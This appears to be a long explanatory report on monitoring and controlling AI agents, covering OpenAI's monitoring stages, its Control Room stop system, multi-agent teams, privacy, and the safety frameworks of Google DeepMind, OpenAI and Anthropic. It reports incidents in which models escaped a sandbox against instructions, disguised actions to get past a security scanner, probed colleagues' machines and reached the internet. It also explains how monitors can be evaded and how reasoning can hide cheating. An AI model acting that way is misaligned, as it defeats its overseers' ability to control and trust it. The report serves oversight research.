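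In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and then published its work. This resembles a prompt injection, except that nobody had planted the contest's instructions to deceive the agent. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

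In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them from the servers that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing, with the stated aim of getting past the scanner.

OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. A check that judges each action separately misses the most revealing fact in this case, which is that a scanner had just rejected the same thing. That rejection, if still in a monitor's record, would have been a good reason to treat the next steps as suspicious.

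OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models tended to forget their instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect, and added a monitor that checks the agent's whole trajectory for signs that it is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

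Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the agent started a second agent with its permission checks off, although it had no need to. In another, it explored other running machines without good reason and tried, but failed, to enter some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on one machine. No safeguard stopped that command, which had no effect only because it happened to time out.

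These replays are modest evidence, though real failures make good test cases. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed or what share the safeguards caught. The model doesn't always misbehave again in a replay, so a replay that raises no alert may have had nothing to catch. OpenAI also designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so they may do worse against new ones. After restoring limited access, the company saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks to 20 July.

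Reading whole trajectories can also take a lot of compute. If a monitor rereads everything from the start after each of *n* actions, it processes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 actions, or 500,500 for a 1,000-action task. Rereading only after every 50th action reduces the total to 10,500, but the agent may take 50 more actions before the monitor checks again. A monitor that can reuse its earlier processing or work from a running summary needs less compute, though a summary may omit an important detail.

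### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that agents at a company take 1,000,000 actions in a week and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and somewhat overstate how well monitors perform. The monitor catches 90 harmful actions, misses ten, and flags about 5,000 harmless ones. Staff therefore receive about 5,090 alarms, of which roughly one in 57 is real.

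In general, if a fraction *π* of actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a fraction *r* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than the detection rate *r*. Perfect detection would raise the number of real alarms only from 90 to 100. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009%.

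Reviewing that week's alarms would take people about 850 hours at ten minutes per alarm, and almost all the actions they reviewed would be harmless. They would soon start dismissing alarms without reading them, like users who approve permission prompts unread. Pausing the agent automatically at every alarm would be no better. If the million actions came from 1,000 tasks of 1,000 actions each, and false alarms occurred at random, about 99% of the tasks would be stopped at least once by a false alarm.

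A second reviewer can filter out most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower, more capable model examines the 5,090 flagged actions and passes 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones to people. They then receive about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones. Checking these takes about 31 hours instead of 850, but about 14 harmful actions are missed instead of ten.

Reviewing in stages also saves compute. If the second reviewer uses 100 times as much compute per action as the first, running it on every action would take 100 million units. Running the first reviewer on every action and the second only on those it flags would take about 1.5 million.

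The first stage is the weak point of this arrangement because no later reviewer examines what it lets through. It should therefore err on the side of raising alarms, as the quick check in Claude Code's auto mode does. Its misses are also hard to measure. In the example, ten harmful actions are among some 995,000 unflagged ones, and an auditor who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one. Operators have to estimate the miss rate by testing the monitor on known attacks.

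### OpenAI's staged monitoring

OpenAI announced a staged system in August 2026, after its models had breached Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a first stage that reads the model's activations at every token (a word or part of a word). This sort of detector, often called a probe, can be very simple. A basic probe computes the score *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the vector of activations at one token, and developers have fitted the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. A score above a set level raises an alarm. The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed *h* to produce its text.

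Suspicious cases go to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. They examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by late October the system had four automated layers before any human response: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

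OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run a model on the work being monitored. The percentage varies widely between kinds of work. The estimate doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing, and a spokesperson said that it reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It is therefore a poor guide to what a business would pay to monitor its own email agent.

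OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default for the most serious alarms, but it would stop far too much work if it applied to all 5,090 alarms in the example.

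The two periods together allow almost an hour between detection and a pause, during which an agent that acts every ten seconds can take almost 360 actions. The August rule also relied on staff to carry out the pause.

Another weakness was that, before August, OpenAI did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools, because it had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest. The new rules covered all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its frontier models with tools.

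OpenAI checks its monitoring system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several new weaknesses in the version before the August changes.

### The limits of written reasoning

The long-running model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was trying to get past the scanner. Without those words, a monitor would have had to infer its purpose from a series of technical steps. OpenAI now tests during training and before release how easy a model is to monitor. It counts a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

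A model may decide to cheat without saying so in its written reasoning, and training can make this worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, and the developer might mistake this for better behaviour. The October account of OpenAI's monitoring treats avoiding this incentive as a problem in its own right.

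An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor into judging the agent too favourably. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier for this reason, whereas OpenAI's investigators read the reasoning. Both choices are defensible, and a monitor could combine them by letting reasoning raise suspicion but never lower it. The monitor would then treat an admission that the agent is evading a scanner as evidence against it, but would ignore a claim that the user had agreed unless it found the agreement in the user's own messages.

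Probes offer some protection because they don't depend on what the model writes. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the AI research company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal as the model works.

Probes are less certain to catch an agent that resists detection. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, covers two probe systems, one of them from Google DeepMind, and describes such probes as practical safeguards that need little compute. But both systems look for misuse by people, and neither addresses the possibility that a model learns to evade its probe during training. In Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against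 every method.

### From an alarm to a stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got online from a sandbox that should have had no internet access. While working on a task that involved searching for information, it used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

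Detection took under a tenth of the total time, so a better monitor could have saved at most 12 minutes. A working automatic stop would have saved about two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, added blocks in two independent layers of the network, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitor sends Control Room the job's ID, and Control Room marks the job as stopped. An agent needs new output from its model for every step, so the job soon requests more. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has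 permission and, because it doesn't, rejects the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one anew. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

This design has two advantages over a stop button in each program. It works even if a researcher forgot to write one, because every program has to go through the same point to reach the model. It also fails closed, so the system refuses all requests for model output if Control Room breaks down or someone switches it off or tampers with it. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself. However, an ordinary fault in Control Room also halts the research that depends on it. By November, this protection covered all of OpenAI's research with frontier models, and the company was extending it to other research.

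*OpenAI's Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how these controls change as a model moves from research to release. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. If the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and stops the work automatically. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, Slack and the company's source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's training and on monitors that look for confidential data leaving the company.

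Cutting off a model's output doesn't end everything the agent has started. A script can keep running if it no longer needs the model, emails already sent can't be taken back, and a stolen password still works. The operator also has to end the processes in the sandbox, cancel the agent's credentials and remove any tasks it has scheduled. A sudden stop can do damage too, for example if the agent has moved only half a customer database to a new server. For work like that, the operator needs a way to restore the earlier state, or a safe point at which the agent can pause.

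Control Room applies only to OpenAI's research. The company says its service for customers is more centralised and already has its own way to take models offline. An outside authority would find it harder to order a shutdown. Members of the US Congress have proposed laws requiring a "kill switch". But Stan notes, citing Bloomberg, that large models run in data centres around the world built to survive the loss of any one part, and that a company may not control all of those data centres.

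### Teams of agents

Many tasks now involve several agents. A team of agents could be less safe than a single agent if each member leaves problems to the others. Psychologists call this tendency diffusion of responsibility, and it often occurs in human groups.

Suppose that a single agent checks for a certain danger 90% of the time, so that the check is missing in 10% of tasks. In a team of five, each agent checks only 30% of the time because it assumes that another will. If they decide independently, nobody checks in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of tasks. The team has five chances to notice the danger and still does worse than one agent alone. (The percentages are invented.)

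Srinivasan and colleagues found that group chats and mutual criticism among agents did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, and so did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Both remedies make it clear what someone has to check, which fits the diagnosis. Operators can easily add them through instructions. Because they rely on instructions, they remain probabilistic controls, and a safety lead can overlook a danger or follow a planted instruction like any other agent.

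A monitor outside a team of agents has to follow the team as a whole. One agent may collect customer records for a report, a second may shorten them and a third may send them out, and each trajectory may look reasonable if the monitor reads it alone. A stop must also cover the whole team, or the remaining agents may restart the work of the one the operator shut down.

Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when a monitor watches a large team of agents. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow. If each agent in a team that size took one action a minute, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would raise 50 false alarms every minute.

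### Monitoring and privacy

To be useful, an agent reads the user's mail, files and conversations, and a monitor has to read them too. Much of the mail comes from people who never agreed to let an agent or a monitor read it. False alarms make the intrusion worse. In the example with a million actions, people who reviewed every alarm would look into about 5,000 harmless actions a week. Staged review cuts that to about 100, although the machines still read everything.

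Reviewing several accounts together has a similar drawback. It helps OpenAI catch an attacker who spreads work across many accounts, but it can also link the accounts of someone who kept them apart for innocent reasons, such as a doctor who separates patients' questions from personal ones. Inside a company, a monitor that follows an agent through the staff's chat and source code also records what the employees were doing.

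Logs need protection because a complete record of tool results will contain any password the agent came across, just as the memory of Microsoft's repair agent ended up containing a customer's credential. An operator can remove recognisable secrets before storing the log, restrict who can open the full record, require a reason each time, and delete the record after a fixed period. But if the operator keeps logs for 30 days and someone discovers a break-in after 90, the record of how the agent got in will be gone.

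## How do developers tie controls on agents to a model's capability?

Isolation, staged monitoring and staff on call are expensive and slow research down, so developers concentrate them on the models that could do the most harm. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all use capability tests to help identify these models. Under their frameworks, a worrying result starts a review, but for the most part it doesn't automatically trigger a specific restriction, such as cutting off an agent's internet access. In the review, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, partly by citing limits on what the agent can access.

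### Google DeepMind's route from test to decision

Google assesses each new frontier model against the Critical Capability Levels in its framework before the model's first external release. It relies mainly on early warning evaluations, tests built around specific ways a model could contribute to severe harm. It also sets a lower alert threshold for each level, which should give notice if a model might reach that level before the next assessment.

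Suppose that a critical level corresponds to a score of 80% on some set of tasks, and that scores rise by at most 10 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 70% gives enough notice, because a model that scores below 70% today won't reach 80% before the next test. In general, if the critical level is at *C* and the largest likely gain between assessments is *g*, the alert threshold should be no higher than *C* − *g*. If a new training method adds 20 points, though, a model could go from 65% to 85% without setting off an alert. Google says it may test more often or move its thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. (The scores here are invented, and Google's thresholds may also draw on expert judgement.)

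After an alert, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and then draws up a response plan. The alert doesn't restrict anything by itself. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, Google may just reset the alert.

Google's examples of safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse, verifying users and patching jailbreaks. Its framework treats AI research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) together as a separate kind of risk. Agent-level controls enter the framework under this risk, where Google's examples start with "limiting affordances" and continue with monitoring, auditing and further training. Taking away an agent's internet access, for example, leaves the model as capable as before, but it counts towards making the deployment acceptable.

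Google then assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place. For misalignment, it considers how well the safeguards held up in tests, how large the deployment is, how the model tends to behave and how serious related incidents have been. If the model has reached a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the deployment is acceptably safe. For an agent that writes code inside the company, the argument might be that the agent can't change live systems without a review and that a monitor caught nearly all the sabotage testers attempted. The "appropriate governance function", as Google calls it, then decides whether to accept the risk.

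Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if the model has become meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the original justification. Both conditions concern the model, so neither is met when a customer connects an unchanged model to a payment system, even though the agent can then do more damage. Google can still revise its assessment if it learns of incidents after release.

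### Why Google's rules differ for internal use

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models in its research and operations. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google requires the residual risk to be acceptable before external release, but not before internal deployment. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, and Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to guard against misuse by its own staff.

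Misalignment doesn't require such a person. An internal agent may also have access to source code and research systems that no customer's agent could reach. For AI research and misalignment, Google therefore applies the same test to external releases and to "high-risk internal deployments". It doesn't require this assessment before further training, although it says it applies safeguards during training where appropriate. This may leave a gap, because agents can also act during training, as the OpenAI agent that got online on 20 September did.

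The level most relevant to agents is called Stealth and Situational Awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use details of the setting it runs in, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. For example, an agent might work out that its monitor checks only shell commands, and then use a different tool to do something it is not supposed to do. A model reaches this level when it has enough of both abilities that Google can't rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

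This is a Tracked Capability Level, so Google doesn't have to set an alert threshold or write a safety case for it. Instead, Google periodically assesses the residual risk, including from high-risk internal deployments. If that risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitors that read the model's written reasoning. A model can reach the level without Google adding a monitor if existing defences are good enough.

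Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. This seems the weakest part of the process, because evidence about propensities comes largely from watching the model's behavior, and a model at this level may be able to tell when someone is watching. Limits on access are better evidence because they don't depend on the model behaving the same way in deployment as in tests.

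These terms come from version 3.1, and Google appears to have changed some of its tracked levels in September. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a roadmap for controlling the agents it uses internally.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. That threshold is far higher than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules.

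OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to agents as well as models. It requires OpenAI to test, for example, any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even one for internal use only. A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model can also require a new review.

The process starts with automated tests, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each and the risk that remains. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

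The advisory group has limited independence because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. It is also disputed whether the preparedness team, which does the underlying work, still exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it remains.

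OpenAI considers two ways in which a capable model could cause severe harm. A malicious user could exploit it, or the model could act harmfully on its own. To show that it has dealt with the second danger, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims:

- The model isn't capable of carrying out the harm autonomously.
- It applies human values reliably, even without instructions.
- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out the harm.
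- People and other AI systems oversee its actions well enough to prevent the harm.
- The system around it denies it the access it would need.

The last two claims depend on agent-level controls. OpenAI's examples of oversight include monitors, required human approval and a log that nobody can edit. Its examples of access controls include limits on the use of the internet, credentials, files and memory. OpenAI describes all of these as illustrations, so a High rating doesn't require it to use any particular one.

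It also suggests how to test them. For instance, approval gates could count as effective if studies show that users with the right expertise reliably understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. That would be a demanding standard. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 86.4% approved a clearly dangerous command, although they saw ordinary permission prompts rather than a monitor's warnings.

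The safeguards OpenAI requires for a High rating differ across the three categories. A High rating in biology requires safeguards against misuse before external release. A High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that can break out of a sandbox could disable the controls on every other risk. A High rating in AI self-improvement requires only security controls, even though a model with that rating would be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a research assistant. OpenAI also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model rated High in any category.

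### ChatGPT agent and the High rating for biology

In June 2025, as its models approached the High capability threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and as a precaution treated it as having reached that threshold.

The rating addressed whether a user with basic training could get meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Tools are relevant because OpenAI's tests of biological capability include whether a system can order materials over the internet. But the resulting safeguards target users who seek such help, and do little to protect a user whose agent obeys a planted instruction or overspends on groceries. OpenAI had to address those problems through the product's confirmations and limits.

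### Astra and the first Critical rating

OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, sets a stricter rule for Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. At the time of publication, OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The framework had not changed when OpenAI first had to consider the rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow development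 until it had the right safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra from "cannot rule out" to a Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws during that test. In separate expert-led assessments, it found others in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

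Several pauses overlapped during this period, for two different reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Other work resumed gradually as it met the new requirements, starting with safety research. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

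OpenAI continued the development work that met its new controls and paused the rest, even though the model might be Critical. This arguably satisfies the framework, if the requirements announced in August count as the missing Critical standard. But OpenAI wrote those requirements after the test results had come in, while it was preparing to release the model.

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards minimised the risk enough for release. To guard against malicious users, it trained the model to refuse more requests and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and investigations of suspicious accounts to deal with attempts that get past the model.

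OpenAI guarded against unauthorised actions by the model through training and monitors that can stop a task. If the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the task continue. In software that calls the model directly, the task stops instead. OpenAI warned that false alarms could interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity.

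OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack honeypots, which are tempting targets planted for the test. The tests were based on the Hugging Face break-in and used very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had just refused an action. These results are large improvements on failures OpenAI already knew about, but they are weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations. The zeros are also hard to interpret because OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests.

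### OpenAI's controls from training to release

According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass an OpenAI safety review before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before release. The table lists the main requirements at each stage as of November.

| Stage | Checks before or during the stage | Controls on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break the isolation | No internet during frontier training; three layers of isolation; monitoring and an automatic stop |
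| Internal deployment | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor | Automated review of risky actions in Codex as a rule; misuse classifiers; monitoring for data theft |
| External release | More safety tests, plus outside testing for the most capable models | Classifiers and monitors; vetted access to some capabilities; investigations of misuse |

The three layers in research are a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer it runs on, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. An agent that escapes its sandbox should still have two barriers between it and the outside world.

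OpenAI confines a model most tightly before anyone outside the company can use it, partly because the model hasn't finished its safety training. Researchers may also run it on a larger scale than customers do, and training produces huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage.

Before deploying a new model internally, OpenAI replays records of its employees' Codex sessions to see how the model would behave in the same situations. These replays usefully complement artificial tests because the situations come from real work. Before external release, OpenAI reviews the alerts that monitors raised while employees were using the model, so problems too rare to appear in a test can still affect the release decision.

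These requirements have made controls less dependent on capability thresholds. OpenAI's August monitoring rules still depended mainly on whether a model was as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. By November, the rules applied to any frontier model with tools, whether or not it had reached a Critical threshold.

OpenAI has not yet brought these rules together in a new Preparedness Framework. In August, it promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By late November, OpenAI had not published a successor to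 version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which therefore omits most of the controls that OpenAI now says it applies to its agents.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold and its reports

Anthropic's framework covers internal agents mainly in the context of AI research. An AI that speeds up AI research could help produce more dangerous models before anyone has prepared for them. It would also probably work as an agent inside the company, with access to code and experiments that it could sabotage.

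Anthropic sets its threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and not doubling researchers' productivity. The difference can be large. Suppose that progress depends equally on research labour *L* and computing power *K*, so that its rate is proportional to √(*LK*). Doubling *L* alone then raises the rate by only about 41%, and researchers would have to become four times as productive to double it. (The formula is a simplification, but progress in AI clearly depends on computing power as well as labour.)

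OpenAI and Google set different thresholds from Anthropic's. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's first critical level for AI research applies when a model has been used to accelerate progress "substantially" beyond historical rates, but Google doesn't specify a figure. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

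All of these measures lag behind the risk. By the time a company can show that progress has doubled, its agents have probably been doing much of the research for months. OpenAI and Google also have criteria based on what a model can do, such as whether it could replace a team of researchers, but Anthropic has found such questions hard to answer.

The previous version of Anthropic's policy included a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

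Anthropic therefore did not rely on the threshold alone. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and on 10 February it published the one for Opus 4.6. This trigger is much easier to apply than the threshold, because developers can usually tell whether a new model is clearly better than an old one, even if they can't agree on whether it could do a junior researcher's job. An agent's permissions and monitors matter to such a report because they affect what a misaligned model could do without being caught or stopped.

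Version 3 followed two weeks later and extended the idea with Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals. In April, Anthropic said it had met two of those goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. The other was to produce an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both steps were useful, but neither shows that an agent has become safer.

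Companies can adapt reports to new kinds of agent without setting a new threshold for each one, but they can also report a risk candidly and continue anyway. Under version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic remains free to pause development when it considers this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require a pause. Because such a pause is optional, outsiders can't hold the company to it.

Since version 3.2, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

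### The three frameworks compared

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can trigger controls on agents | The stealth level or an AI research level, if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable | High for cybersecurity, or Critical in any category; since 2026, also a frontier model's use of tools | The AI research threshold; Risk Reports apply whether or not a model has reached it |
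| Deployments covered | External release; for misalignment, also high-risk internal use | External release; large-scale internal use at High for cybersecurity; development at Critical | Risk Reports cover all deployed models |
| Who decides | An internal governance function | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice; the board can reverse the decision | Anthropic, with possible external review of its Risk Reports |
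| What the developer commits to | No covered deployment until it accepts the residual risk | Sufficient safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Publishing Risk Reports and a roadmap of goals |

All three developers largely use their own judgement to choose permissions, sandboxes and monitors. OpenAI's framework goes furthest in covering development as well as deployment, but only at the Critical level. Google's framework distinguishes most clearly between dangers from users and dangers from the model. Anthropic's depends least on deciding exactly when a model has reached a capability threshold.

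### Are the commitments too vague?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, praises OpenAI for a more sensible structure and for covering misalignment during internal deployment. It objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk has little force if the company making it also decides what is sufficient. Google's "acceptable level" has the same problem. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis and that it balances safety with innovation.

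OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a threshold that it must meet. In its September announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra's refusal rate was 91.5% but did not give the threshold. That rate would narrowly meet a threshold of 90%, but if the threshold was 95%, other safeguards had to make up the difference. Outsiders can see that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether it met a standard that OpenAI had set in advance.

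Critics also object to a clause, reported by Fortune (2025), that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's conditions require it to confirm that the rival has done so, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase.

OpenAI's clause makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get the same dangerous help from another company's model, refusing to provide it prevents less harm. The clause makes much less sense for misalignment, because another developer's weak safeguards do nothing to stop OpenAI's own agent from breaking out of a sandbox. Under its framework, Google considers what other public models can do when it assesses safeguards against misuse, but does not list this as a factor for misalignment. OpenAI's clause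 applies to a whole capability area without distinguishing between the two risks.

Developers reply that fixed rules become outdated, and there is good evidence for this. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found several minor breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late because staff wanted to improve their methods, so it extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It had also promised a safety buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale, but this rule was no help because its tests could not predict capabilities precisely enough to confirm the buffer.

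OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the same point. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. An internal test may not count as large-scale deployment, so a company that did only what the text requires could have run one without those safeguards. The broader monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August went beyond its framework, and waiting for a formal revision would have been worse.

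But the need to revise rules doesn't justify writing the standard after seeing the result. OpenAI had more than 16 months between publishing version 2 and rating Astra Critical, and it had said it expected to update the framework first. It could have published provisional Critical standards, including pass marks, and changed them later with an explanation. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions. These don't prevent a company from weakening its promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but they make the change much easier to notice.

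## Could thresholds be set for agents rather than models?

A developer can't tell from a capability threshold, even a precise, published one, which passwords a customer will give an agent. Several proposals therefore grade the deployment by what the agent can access, how long it works without a person, and whether anyone can undo its actions. A higher grade would require stricter controls, whichever model the agent runs on.

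### Grading by the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and divide it into five levels. They treat autonomy as separate from capability and from what they call agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unattended has low agency and high autonomy.

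| Level | User's role | Control left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
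| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down |

The user loses control as the level rises, and Feng and colleagues don't prescribe safeguards to replace that control. They suggest that Level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, would assign the grade. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it operates at a certain level and no higher. That body would then run its own tests and certify the agent's maximum level. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them.

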